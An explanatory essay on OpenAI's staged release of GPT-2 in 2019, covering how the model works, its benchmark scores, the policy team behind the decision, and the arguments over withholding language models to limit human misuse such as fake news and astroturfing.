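# OpenAI's policy team and the staged release of GPT-2

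## What GPT-2 was and how it was released

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, and can therefore write text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. The largest version could write a page or more of coherent prose from a short opening. OpenAI feared misuse, so at first it published only a much smaller version. It then released larger versions in steps, ending with the largest in November 2019.

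OpenAI's policy team helped shape this decision. The team was a small group under Jack Clark that studied the social effects and governance of AI and advised the company on releases. Clark and his colleague Miles Brundage are two of the announcement's seven authors. Much of the argument that followed depends on technical details, above all on what people can do with a copy of a model that they cannot do with a description of it.

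### How a language model writes

GPT-2 handles text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Its vocabulary holds 50,257 of them. Given up to 1,024 tokens of text, it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. After "She poured herself a cup of", a good model gives "tea" and "coffee" high probabilities and "gravel" a very low one. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper behind the announcement, write the probability of a whole text x as the product of these single predictions:

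p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ is the first token, and p(s₂ | s₁) is the probability of the second token given the first.

The model calculates these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. The parameters start out more or less random. The training program runs the model on real text, compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. The parameters' values at the end of training are called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model, and a developer cannot take them back after publishing them.

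To write, the program picks a next token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Always picking the most probable token tends to produce repetitive text, so programs usually sample, drawing the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. For its published examples, OpenAI limited the draw at each step to a fixed number of the most probable tokens, a method called top-k sampling. Because sampling is random, the same opening leads to a different continuation on each run, and some are much better than others. A person who wants one good article can run the program several times and keep the best result.

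Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of texts, to change what it writes. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, describes a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews that could write reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. Fine-tuning usually takes far less data and computing than training a model from scratch, but in 2019 it required access to the model's weights.

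### Size, training data and results

GPT-2 is a family of four models of different sizes, though the name alone usually means the largest, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. All four are transformers, a design from 2017 in which the calculation for each new token draws on all the earlier tokens in view and gives some of them more weight than others. OpenAI changed little in the design of its previous model, GPT, but made the new one more than ten times larger and trained it on more than ten times as much text.

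Earlier researchers had mostly trained language models on one kind of writing, such as news or novels. Large automatic copies of the web offered more variety, but many of their pages were unintelligible. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to filter the web. They collected pages from outgoing links that had earned at least three "karma", the site's points for approval. They then removed duplicates, and all of Wikipedia because so many tests draw on it. The resulting collection, which they called WebText, had slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text.

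GPT-2 drew attention because it was trained only to predict the next word but could also attempt other tasks. Researchers normally trained translation and summarisation systems on thousands of worked examples. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 no such training and instead arranged its input so that doing the task was the natural way to continue the text. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. For translation, they supplied a few pairs of English and French sentences and then an English sentence without its partner. Researchers call this the zero-shot setting. The idea is that the web already contains many passages in which someone translates a phrase or sums up an article, so a model that predicts such passages well must in part be able to do the same.

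On tests of language modelling proper, GPT-2 set new records on seven datasets out of eight. Two further results give a sense of the scale of the advance:

- The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, where only common sense settles the matter. GPT-2 scored 70.7%, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%. The test has only 273 items, so the gain amounts to about 19 questions.
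- LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage that people cannot complete without at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 scored 63.2%, against a previous 59.2% and a human score above 95%. It reached that figure with the help of a filter that ruled out very common words; without the filter it got 52.7%.

The zero-shot results on practical tasks were much poorer. GPT-2's summaries barely scored better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations from French beat some early systems that had also learned without paired examples, but scored 11.5 on the standard scale, while the best such system scored 33.5. Even this surprised the researchers, who had tried to remove all foreign-language pages and found only 10 megabytes of French left in the data. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look things up managed 30 to 50%. It did better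 in reading comprehension, matching or beating three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. But it often seemed to rely on simple tricks, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document. Radford and colleagues called its zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

Scores on most tasks also rose fairly steadily with model size. The smallest model got no more than 1% of the factual questions right. Even the largest could still have fitted its training data more closely, and OpenAI expected more data and computing to bring further gains. Both the scores and this expectation matter to the release, because publishing small models before large ones makes sense only if size is a fair guide to what a model can do.

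The case for caution therefore rested on GPT-2's prose, which was uneven. OpenAI wrote that it took "a few tries to get a good sample". On subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, about half the attempts were reasonable, but on technical or obscure subjects the model could do badly. It repeated itself, changed topic without reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI disclosed that it had picked the published samples by hand, but thought them "not too unrepresentative". In the notes that accompany the code, it also warned that the output is often incoherent or inaccurate in ways that a quick reading does not catch. These flaws were a problem for anyone who wanted a reliable writing tool, but they might not have deterred someone who wanted to fill a website with plausible but worthless text.

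### The four releases

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published the technical paper, the smallest of the four models and the code for sampling from it. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the WebText dataset and the training code. It said it was concerned that people would use large models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and said it would discuss it publicly again in six months. It also acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

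OpenAI's February post did not promise to release the larger models. In May, OpenAI updated the post with a plan for them that used two mechanisms. Staged release meant publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each stage to study the effects. Partnership-based sharing meant giving the unreleased models to chosen research groups. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's closing report, describes all nine months as one staged release that began in February. This matches what came out and when, but it makes OpenAI's plans in February look more settled than they were.

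| 2019 | Parameters as first stated | Parameters as corrected | LAMBADA score | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | 46.0% | Technical paper, sampling code |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | 55.5% | Sample outputs of all four models, part of WebText |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | 60.1% | First version of the closing report, a model legal agreement for sharing |
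| November | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | 63.2% | Final report, a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The LAMBADA column gives a rough idea of what each stage added. The model released in February scored well below the previous record on that test, and the one released in August scored slightly above it. The final model was twice as large but scored only three points higher. One test of word prediction is a poor measure of how convincing or dangerous a text is, but the shrinking gains fit OpenAI's judgement in May that the 345-million-parameter model carried a substantially lower risk of misuse than the largest.

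In its August post, OpenAI named four partners that were studying the new release and the full model: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Each worked under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface that returned samples but not the weights, or both. OpenAI planned to publish the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or misuse of the August model gave it reason to stop, and neither did. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the final release, with code and weights, to 5 November. By then other groups had published larger language models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete test case.

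The two columns of parameter counts describe the same models. OpenAI miscounted at first, and explained in its notes to the code only that the original figures "were wrong due to an error". The February paper and the May update use the old numbers, while the August post and OpenAI's later publications use the new ones. Older articles, and some newer ones that copy from them, still refer to a 117-million or 345-million-parameter model. Thomas confirms the corrected figure for the smallest model in *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* by adding up the parts of the network, which total 124,439,808 parameters, including 38.6 million that only represent the vocabulary. Most writers give the largest model 1.5 billion parameters, though the corrected count rounds to 1.6 billion and some recent sources use that.

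### A weak model by later standards

Readers who know the AI systems of 2026 will find it hard to see why GPT-2 caused worry. It cannot reliably follow an instruction or hold a conversation, and students now download the smallest version to practise on. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates in a note reproduced by Willison (2026) that the original training run used 32 of Google's specialised chips for a week and cost about $43,000. By January 2026 he could train a model with a higher average score on 22 tests in three hours for about $73. In March the time fell to two hours and the cost to about $48, according to the notes to his teaching software, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025). He also compares talking to the resulting model with talking to a kindergartener in those notes.

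*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that they can complete half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people took to do it. That length was about two seconds for GPT-2 and around 110 minutes for the best systems tested in 2025, having doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

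None of this settles the dispute over whether OpenAI was right to hold GPT-2 back, given what it knew in February 2019, and whether the nine-month delay achieved anything. At the time, people compared GPT-2 with earlier programs, whose text usually became incoherent within a few sentences, and they had no record of what happens when anyone can produce passable prose in bulk. The low price of training does count against one hope for the policy, since many companies and universities could have afforded $43,000 even then.

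## How OpenAI's policy team formed and came to the decision

OpenAI's decision to hold back the larger versions of GPT-2 followed about a year of preparation. Some of its staff had asked in print whether AI researchers should sometimes delay publication, and the company had warned that it expected to publish less in future. In February 2019, its new policy team pressed for acting on these ideas.

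### From one post to a team

In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) introduced himself to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on 18 April 2018 as OpenAI's strategy and communications director. The biography that the House published for the hearing lists his subject as AI policy and strategy, which fits his other activities better than a public relations role would. He had recently joined a think tank's task force on AI and national security, and he helped run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in AI.

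By February 2019 Clark was policy director and had researchers working with him. Two of them, Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell, appear with him in the interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, recorded it on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, before the three knew how the release would turn out.

Brundage had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied long-term risks, and had not yet finished his doctorate. He writes on his website that he joined OpenAI in 2018, first as a research scientist on the policy team, so the team probably existed in some form before the end of that year. Askell came from philosophy, and her doctoral thesis at New York University was on infinite ethics, which deals with how to compare outcomes that involve infinitely many people. She first worked at OpenAI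 on a single policy project, then joined as a research scientist sometime between September 2018 and February 2019.

The team grew during the staged release. Irene Solaiman was first author of the final report on GPT-2, and Gretchen Krueger was a co-author. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, had joined OpenAI by the time the team published its report on verifiable claims in 2020.

Clark looked for recruits with an unusual specialty. They also had to show that they understood the technology, because his staff worked alongside the engineers on projects such as GPT-2. Formal qualifications mattered less to him, and he was as willing to hire someone with industry experience and no degree as someone with a doctorate. His own background may explain this. He has a degree in creative writing, reported on neural networks (the kind of program GPT-2 is) for Bloomberg, and taught himself the technical side.

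He told 80,000 Hours that applicants should publish a reasoned disagreement with something an AI company had put out. He thought that someone who had read all the literature and disagreed with none of it had probably not understood it. At that point the team was hiring research scientists, and research assistants who wanted to move into AI policy from other fields. It also expected to need a project manager for work that Clark said included organising events and running internal reviews of whether information was safe to publish.

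### What the team was for

Clark described OpenAI as having three areas: capabilities, safety and policy. Capabilities research made systems more powerful, and safety research tried to make them behave as intended. Policy was meant to help governments and other institutions cope with AI, and to make sure that OpenAI itself, as Clark put it, "has enough constraints placed upon it internally to do the right thing".

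The policy team's internal work required early access to new models. Clark argued that nobody could predict what a system like GPT-2 would be able to do. OpenAI had discovered its ability to summarise, for example, only by testing the trained model. He reasoned that if people learn what a model can do by testing it, policy and safety staff should be among the testers. This is roughly what happened with GPT-2, which Brundage had been using for several months before the announcement. He also produced some of the published samples.

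Clark handled most of the team's dealings with outsiders. He went to Washington every month and spent perhaps half his time talking to officials and others outside the company. He called himself a translator. In his experience, technology companies usually sent a lobbyist or former politician to talk to government, and this person then talked to an engineer at head office, so neither side was well informed. He preferred to meet officials himself and explain where the technology might be in four or five years. His weekly newsletter on AI research, *Import AI*, helped him more than his employer's name did. According to the House biography, it had more than ten thousand readers, and Clark told 80,000 Hours that many of the officials he knew had invited him because they subscribed to it.

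Askell and Brundage did most of the research. Askell studied whether competition between AI developers has to be hostile, and Brundage studied how companies and countries could come to trust one another's conduct. The division of labor was loose, and both sometimes briefed officials. Brundage might also spend part of his week in a coordination meeting on the coming release or arguing with critics on Twitter.

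The three also differed in emphasis. Clark thought that people in AI policy talked too little to armed forces. He believed that armed forces would build AI systems with or without advice, and should at least build safe ones. He prefaced this by saying it might make his two colleagues "slightly mad".

### Two texts that prepared the ground

Before 2018, people who worried about the long-term dangers of AI mostly feared a system that would pursue goals its makers had not intended. The best-known statement of this fear is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane found for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share risky work, is from 2016. Ian Goodfellow, a prominent AI researcher, wrote on Quora that the usual discussion overlooked people who would use AI to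 harm others. He said programs were already defeating the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, and he thought targeted assassination differed from this only in degree.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered the idea in full in February 2018. It had 26 authors, largely from Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, including Brundage, the first author, and Clark. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Shevlane quotes the two steps of the argument that are relevant to publication.

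The first is that AI is dual-use, meaning the same system can serve good and bad ends. A program that examines software for flaws helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. A drone that delivers parcels can be much like one that delivers explosives. The second is that AI spreads quickly. Computers and drones cost money, but software and research findings are easy to obtain, researchers often publish their code with their papers, and others reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. The 26 authors thought that limiting this spread would probably be difficult even where it was desirable.

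They then asked whether researchers should "abstain from or merely delay publishing some findings" for security reasons. They did not answer the question, but they listed different degrees of openness as a priority for further research and called for debate.

Their main recommendations were also general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. The field should learn from others with longer experience of such problems and bring more kinds of people into the discussion. The recommendations did not cover what a laboratory should do with a finished model. A year later, Brundage told 80,000 Hours that some vagueness was unavoidable with so many authors from several institutions. Askell thought the vagueness was also right, because a specific rule against releasing models would do harm if the whole field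 followed it.

By then Brundage had come to think the report was too optimistic about what could be learned from other fields. He doubted that a case study of an influenza virus from five years earlier would help much in understanding a particular AI system. He also admitted that the authors had not foreseen how soon the question would become practical. They had included machine-written text among the threats plausible within five to ten years, without knowing that language models were about to improve sharply.

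In his testimony two months after the report, Clark told Congress that AI developers should restrain themselves because traditional controls did not seem to apply. AI capabilities take the form of software, which spreads widely, runs on ordinary computers, and is developed all over the world. He wanted developers to adopt norms that would make them "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses" and look at their own work as a prospective attacker would. If the field settled on such norms first, he expected them to serve later as templates for law.

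Clark also attached the OpenAI Charter to his testimony. The company had just published it to set out the principles it would follow in pursuing artificial general intelligence, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was making this argument publicly at the time.

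The clause is a forecast, with no test for deciding which results to hold back and no procedure for applying one. It was useful in practice because it publicly committed OpenAI to the general idea ten months before GPT-2, and OpenAI was able to quote it in the announcement. An OpenAI employee who had worked on the Malicious Use report told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" when it comes to publication norms, and that doing something about them was harder.

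### How the decision came about

Shevlane gives the only detailed account of what happened inside OpenAI. Between 2019 and 2021 he conducted 42 interviews with 37 people in AI research, and he gave most of them pseudonyms. Most of this story comes from two OpenAI employees, "Cameron", whom he describes as a senior member of the company, and "Robin". Both seem to have belonged to the policy team. Cameron was speaking in 2020, after OpenAI had released the full model and the public argument had died down, and had reason to present the decision as more deliberate than it was. Shevlane also had limited access to the company and did not set out to study its internal politics. Some points can be checked against the 80,000 Hours interview, though it too gives only the policy team's side.

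OpenAI developed GPT-2 during 2018, and staff throughout the company tried it out, as they did with most new systems. Cameron says nearly all of OpenAI's release decisions begin this way. The policy staff asked colleagues whether they should worry about "deepfakes for text", a name taken from the faked videos then in the news. The answers were confused at first, and Cameron says he was confused too. Samples of the model's writing worried people more than the description had, because earlier programs had produced nothing like them.

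American politics added to the concern. Cameron remembers colleagues telling him not to release the model before the midterm elections in November 2018. Another OpenAI employee mentioned to Shevlane the misinformation that had spread on Facebook during the 2016 and 2018 campaigns. GPT-2 readily wrote news stories about events that had never happened, so it was easy to connect the model with that kind of misinformation.

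The model kept improving during training. In December or January, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news on a laptop, including stories about Theresa May and Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples to colleagues on Slack, the company's messaging system, and said how many attempts each had taken. These messages alarmed people much more.

Reporting the number of attempts was a sensible precaution, but people inside the company still judged the danger informally, by reading striking samples and reacting to them. Shevlane's account of these months mentions no experiment on whether readers believed the text and no estimate of how much it would save a propagandist. On the day of the announcement, Brundage conceded that OpenAI lacked good information on what people were doing with weaker text generators, which left it "flying in the dark" about the most likely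 misuse.

Clark told 80,000 Hours that before the release the team had approached people in several governments, let them experience the model without revealing the exact techniques, and asked what they thought. He said this gave the team a better idea of where the threat lay, but that the team could still have got things badly wrong. He did not name the governments or report their answers.

The last push came from a blog post that Google researchers published on 29 January 2019, sixteen days before OpenAI's announcement. The post described Transformer-XL, a language model design related to GPT-2's, and its list of exciting applications included generating realistic, long articles. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded from it that similar systems were coming from elsewhere and that Google would not experiment with a cautious release. They wanted to raise the subject before anyone else did.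 Shevlane adds that they also had a practical reason to hurry, because holding a model back achieves little once an equivalent is freely available.

Google's post was an awkward reason to withhold GPT-2, because OpenAI's restraint would prevent little misuse if another company was about to publish something equivalent. Brundage acknowledged the general point when he said that the decision might have been different if OpenAI had known that someone else was about to release a model a hundred times larger. But the post made it more urgent to set an example, because the first laboratory to announce such a model would have the best chance of influencing how others handled theirs.

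Setting an example was a separate motive. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding the model mattered because of possible misuse but was "also a symbolic thing", and Robin agreed that it was partly symbolic. Cameron saw a reason to start early, because AI was improving quickly and norms take years to change. If OpenAI began while the danger still looked like "a big joke", researchers might have better habits five years later, when the danger could be serious. Cameron also said that the team had expected an unpleasant reaction. Shevlane describes GPT-2 as "a problem chasing a solution", and says that those who wanted more cautious publishing already had a solution and were looking for a problem to apply it to.

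An 80,000 Hours interview from the day of the announcement makes it unlikely that the 2020 interviewee invented this motive afterwards, when few people still thought GPT-2 dangerous and a symbolic purpose was easier to defend. Brundage said in the interview that laboratories had kept models to themselves before, but that OpenAI was new in explicitly citing misuse as the reason and in trying to make this a norm. Clark said that AI researchers often voiced such worries in private, and that the release was meant to force the conversation into public. He said he would be pleased if the field discussed the matter and concluded that OpenAI had been slightly too extreme, because everyone would then know better where the line should be. Fear of misuse and the wish to set a precedent were both present from the start, but the surviving accounts do not show how much weight each carried.

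OpenAI published the small model in February under the standard MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the software, and added a request that they use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output. Shevlane doubts that the request is legally binding and knows of no attempt to enforce it. Robin told him in 2021 that OpenAI had considered using licences to tackle misuse of its models, but that no company can enforce them everywhere, for example against an authoritarian government.

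### Whether the team decided or advised

Shevlane writes that the policy team "played a leading role" in the staged release, but this does not mean the team could hold a model back on its own authority. Neither his interviewees nor the three people who spoke to 80,000 Hours say who gave final approval or whether OpenAI's board discussed the matter.

Clark's job sounds like an adviser's, because he described having to persuade colleagues, which a team with a veto would have had less need to do. He told 80,000 Hours that someone in policy who believes strongly in a position may have to "go and get the rest of the org to believe that". He found this hard at a technical company, where most decision-makers think in numbers and policy arguments are seldom numerical. He said it often worked, though not always.

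He did want the team to have firmer powers, and said in the same interview that it was beginning to create "real controls" over OpenAI, which would cover board decisions and limit other teams. He saw this partly as a test of the team's larger ambitions, because if the roughly 100 to 120 people then at OpenAI could not agree to limits on their own work, there was little hope of persuading the rest of the world. His wording suggests that these controls were still being developed when OpenAI announced GPT-2.

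Most likely, the policy team proposed withholding the model, argued for doing so over several months and helped write the public explanation, while the company made the decision. By 14 February, the researchers who built GPT-2 had come to support withholding the model, or at least to accept it. Alec Radford is the first author on both the technical paper and the announcement.

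## The case for withholding the full model

People who defended OpenAI's decision made two arguments. The first was that GPT-2 itself was dangerous because cheap, fluent text would help people deceive others. OpenAI could not take the weights back after publishing them, they argued, and even a short delay would give others time to prepare. The second was that the decision would set a precedent for later models. They said AI researchers needed to practise restraint before their work became dangerous, and a laboratory that held something back should say so and explain why. This second argument can hold even if GPT-2 was harmless, and some supporters relied on it almost entirely.

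### What cheap text would change

In February 2019 OpenAI named four malicious uses of language models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and sending spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. People were already doing all of this by hand, but OpenAI warned that these models, together with recent work on synthetic images, audio and video, were making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper.

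Someone who runs a fake campaign by hand has to write every comment or pay another person to do it. With GPT-2, they can instead read the program's attempts and keep the usable ones. On a familiar subject, about half the attempts were reasonable, so they would read two on average for each one kept. Anyone with the weights can also run many copies at once. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that GPT-2 wrote "at a superhuman rate and scale", and that people judging its social impact should consider speed and quantity as well as quality.

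The most detailed example is *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), an essay by Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, in the online magazine The Gradient. He was most worried about astroturfing, the faking of public support for a cause. Astroturfers could post near-identical messages in bulk, which was cheap but easy to spot, or pay people to write varied ones, which was slow and expensive. Zelikman pointed to the fake comments in favour of ending American net neutrality rules, which were detected because nearly all of them had the same format. GPT-2 could instantly write short, varied comments on any article. He thought its tendency to contradict itself over several paragraphs would hardly matter in a two-sentence comment, or in fake news, which in his view only had to repeat roughly what the headline said.

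Zelikman's example fits what GPT-2 could do, but it assumes writing was the expensive part of such campaigns. Organisers also need accounts that look real and people who will read the posts, and GPT-2 provided neither.

OpenAI expected good uses too, including writing assistants and better translation, and did not say that the harm would be greater. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, Askell and Brundage said in the week of the announcement that they were not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. They treated this doubt as a reason to wait. Nick Cammarata, another OpenAI researcher, told Zelikman that he was sad about the tinkerers who could have built new applications or startups on the model, but still thought OpenAI had acted responsibly.

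### Irreversible release and the value of delay

A laboratory unsure whether a model is dangerous has reason to wait, because it can publish the model later but cannot withdraw it once published. The law professor Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, calls this the Pandora's box problem. She also warns that a strict rule of caution would block a great deal of useful research, since nobody can fully predict how people will misuse a technology. Irreversibility is a good reason to wait only when there is a specific danger and something to learn or do in the meantime.

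*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes an "access ratchet". People with bad intentions must first learn that a capability exists, then turn it into something they can use, and then find it worth using. Each step makes access harder to reverse. A lack of known misuse is weak evidence of safety, because the capability may still be at an early step. The paper's example is Face2Face, a program that changes a person's expression in live video. It had existed for three years, but its developers had not shared the code and nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product.

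OpenAI likewise published a paper and held back the working model. This was unusual because AI researchers treat the model as part of the scientific record. Shevlane explains that the best description of a model is the model itself, which others need to check the results. But the model is also a tool that anyone can use, and he writes that models spread around the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people treat them as knowledge. OpenAI did not try to restrict the ideas behind GPT-2. It wrote that they were so central to AI that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field.

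Others could still reproduce the model. OpenAI said only that its strategy would initially limit who could publish an equivalent and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. Zelikman expected a copy online within a few months. He also conceded that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain from such a model, could build their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication makes the most difference to people who can use a result but could not have produced it, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". A state agency with its own AI researchers is above this range, and someone who cannot run a program is below it. Published weights are especially useful to people without the money to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a laboratory should consider everyone who might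 do harm, not only the most capable. On this view, withholding GPT-2 would mainly hinder small operators such as spammers and hobbyists, which is a much more modest aim than stopping state propaganda.

They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every laboratory reasons this way, all will publish. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a sensible test for a shared rule, but it does not make one laboratory's delay more effective when others ignore the rule.

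Supporters disagreed about what the delay was for. OpenAI wanted researchers to work on detection, the public to become more sceptical, and governments to monitor the spread of AI and measure its progress. Zelikman hoped for new laws. He would have preferred a delay of a fixed number of months, but he did not believe that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time.

### How staged release and model sharing worked

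Staged release was meant to produce evidence as well as time, because what people did with one model would inform the decision on the next. Before releasing the 345-million-parameter model in May, OpenAI weighed these factors:

- how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much of the work a person still had to do
- how likely other groups were to replicate and publish the larger models, and when
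- evidence of actual use, and experts' inferences about uses that OpenAI could not observe
- demonstrations of what was possible, such as the fine-tuned version that wrote product reviews
- how much people wanted the models for beneficial purposes
- advice from experts and other interested parties

OpenAI judged that the May model was riskier than the February one, but that many groups could already train something similar. It admitted that it was still uncertain about some of the factors and gave no weights or thresholds for combining them, so another laboratory could consider the same factors but could not reproduce the judgement. Watching people use the smaller models would also not reveal any misuse that might become worthwhile only with the largest one.

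With the May release, OpenAI published about 250,000 samples from each of the four models at each sampling setting, and a first analysis of how to detect them. Researchers could therefore study text from the largest model six months before they could download the model.

Partnership-based sharing was meant for research that needed the model itself. Askell and Brundage had mentioned the idea in February, and OpenAI named four partners in August. Cornell studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas examined whether GPT-2's text remains detectable after fine-tuning.

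OpenAI also published its non-commercial sharing agreement to help other organisations start similar schemes. Without such a scheme, a researcher who received a request for a model usually tried to find out who was asking, often through what Ovadya and Whittlestone call "error-prone ad-hoc Googling".

Crootof notes that closed publication systematically favours large research institutions over small ones. She thought OpenAI's partnerships reduced this problem, though they did so only for the groups OpenAI chose. OpenAI concluded that both methods were worth repeating, as MIT Technology Review reported, and that they had helped it anticipate malicious uses.

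### The comparison with computer security and biology

OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means that someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells the company that makes it, then publishes the details once the company has had time to write a correction, called a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publication usually improves security in this field. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw by themselves, so keeping it secret gives little protection.

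GPT-2 fits this pattern badly. It exploits people's habit of assuming that a person wrote the fluent text they are reading, which no company could patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is useful and deeply ingrained, and no software update can replace it. Warning the public to distrust what they read may also make them distrust true information.

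A program that detects machine-written text is the closest equivalent to a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a fake-news generator that University of Washington researchers built partly to improve detection. When the researchers used their detector to filter Grover's output, the detector had more trouble with the remaining articles unless they trained it on many new examples. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out all the benefits of open science beyond security, so their conclusion does not by itself show that OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2.

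The missing patch is also a problem for OpenAI's side. In computer security, delaying publication gives time to make a patch, and the finder can publish once it is ready. Nothing similar could show that society was ready for GPT-2. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, also say that the analogy "is not exact", but they think it prompts useful questions about how long defences would take to build and whether a few central organisations could put them in place if warned early. For GPT-2, those organisations would have been mainly the large social media companies, which had their own AI researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe think such companies would often make the relevant discoveries without help.

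Biology is a closer match in one respect, since some diseases have no vaccine. Research on how to make a dangerous virus does little for defence if nobody can develop a treatment in time. Biologists have also long matched their precautions to the danger. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe how laboratories sort microorganisms into risk groups. Staff can handle the mildest on an open bench, while Ebola requires an airlock and special clothing. Public bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention define the levels, and outside inspectors check the laboratories. OpenAI's stages also went from lower to higher risk, but OpenAI defined them itself and no outsider checked its judgement. Ovadya and Whittlestone caution that they had not examined how well such rules work, even in biology.

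### The argument from precedent

Ovadya and Whittlestone also note that the argument from precedent depends on expecting much more capable AI fairly soon, and expecting the potential for harm to grow with it. People who expect both have reason to develop careful publication habits whatever the harm today, unless they think that restrictions will never work. Disagreement over the argument is therefore about the future of AI, and testing GPT-2 cannot resolve it.

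Zelikman argued on practical grounds for starting early. He called GPT-2 "a good toy example" and wanted researchers to work out their expectations on cases where a mistake would do little harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "slow drip problem" that supports his argument, in which research advances so gradually that it is hard to say where it becomes dangerous. Researchers who wait for an obvious danger may have no procedure ready when one arrives.

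A drawback of practising early is that people who hear a warning about a harmless model may take the next one less seriously. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

OpenAI's other aim was to set an example of being open about withholding a model. Askell told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI was not trying to deceive anyone, and that people who disagreed with the decision could at least see roughly how OpenAI had reached it. Clark compared OpenAI to the maker of a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers would not lead their publicity with the leak, but OpenAI had done roughly that, hoping for a better discussion in the press.

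Crootof gives a stronger reason for openness, which is that a company can exaggerate a danger to hide a commercial motive. If the company explains what its system can do and why it is withholding it, others can judge whether the reasons are credible and criticise the company if they are not. She expected such criticism to sharpen the norms. Outsiders could only partly judge OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-2, since most had to rely on samples and the smaller models.

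Openness can also help people who want to misuse the research. Ovadya and Whittlestone call research that draws attention to a harmful idea an "attention hazard", and they suggest care in discussing malicious uses with the press. But they add that public concern may persuade technology companies to build defences. OpenAI's announcement carried this risk and offered this benefit, while quietly refusing to publish would have avoided the risk but lost the benefit.

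CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and emerging technology, described reactions to the decision in policy and governance circles as "largely positive", even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky, while many machine learning researchers were critical. Crootof praised OpenAI for starting a necessary discussion "regardless of whether GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold". These supporters endorsed the precedent, so their support is poor evidence that the model was dangerous.

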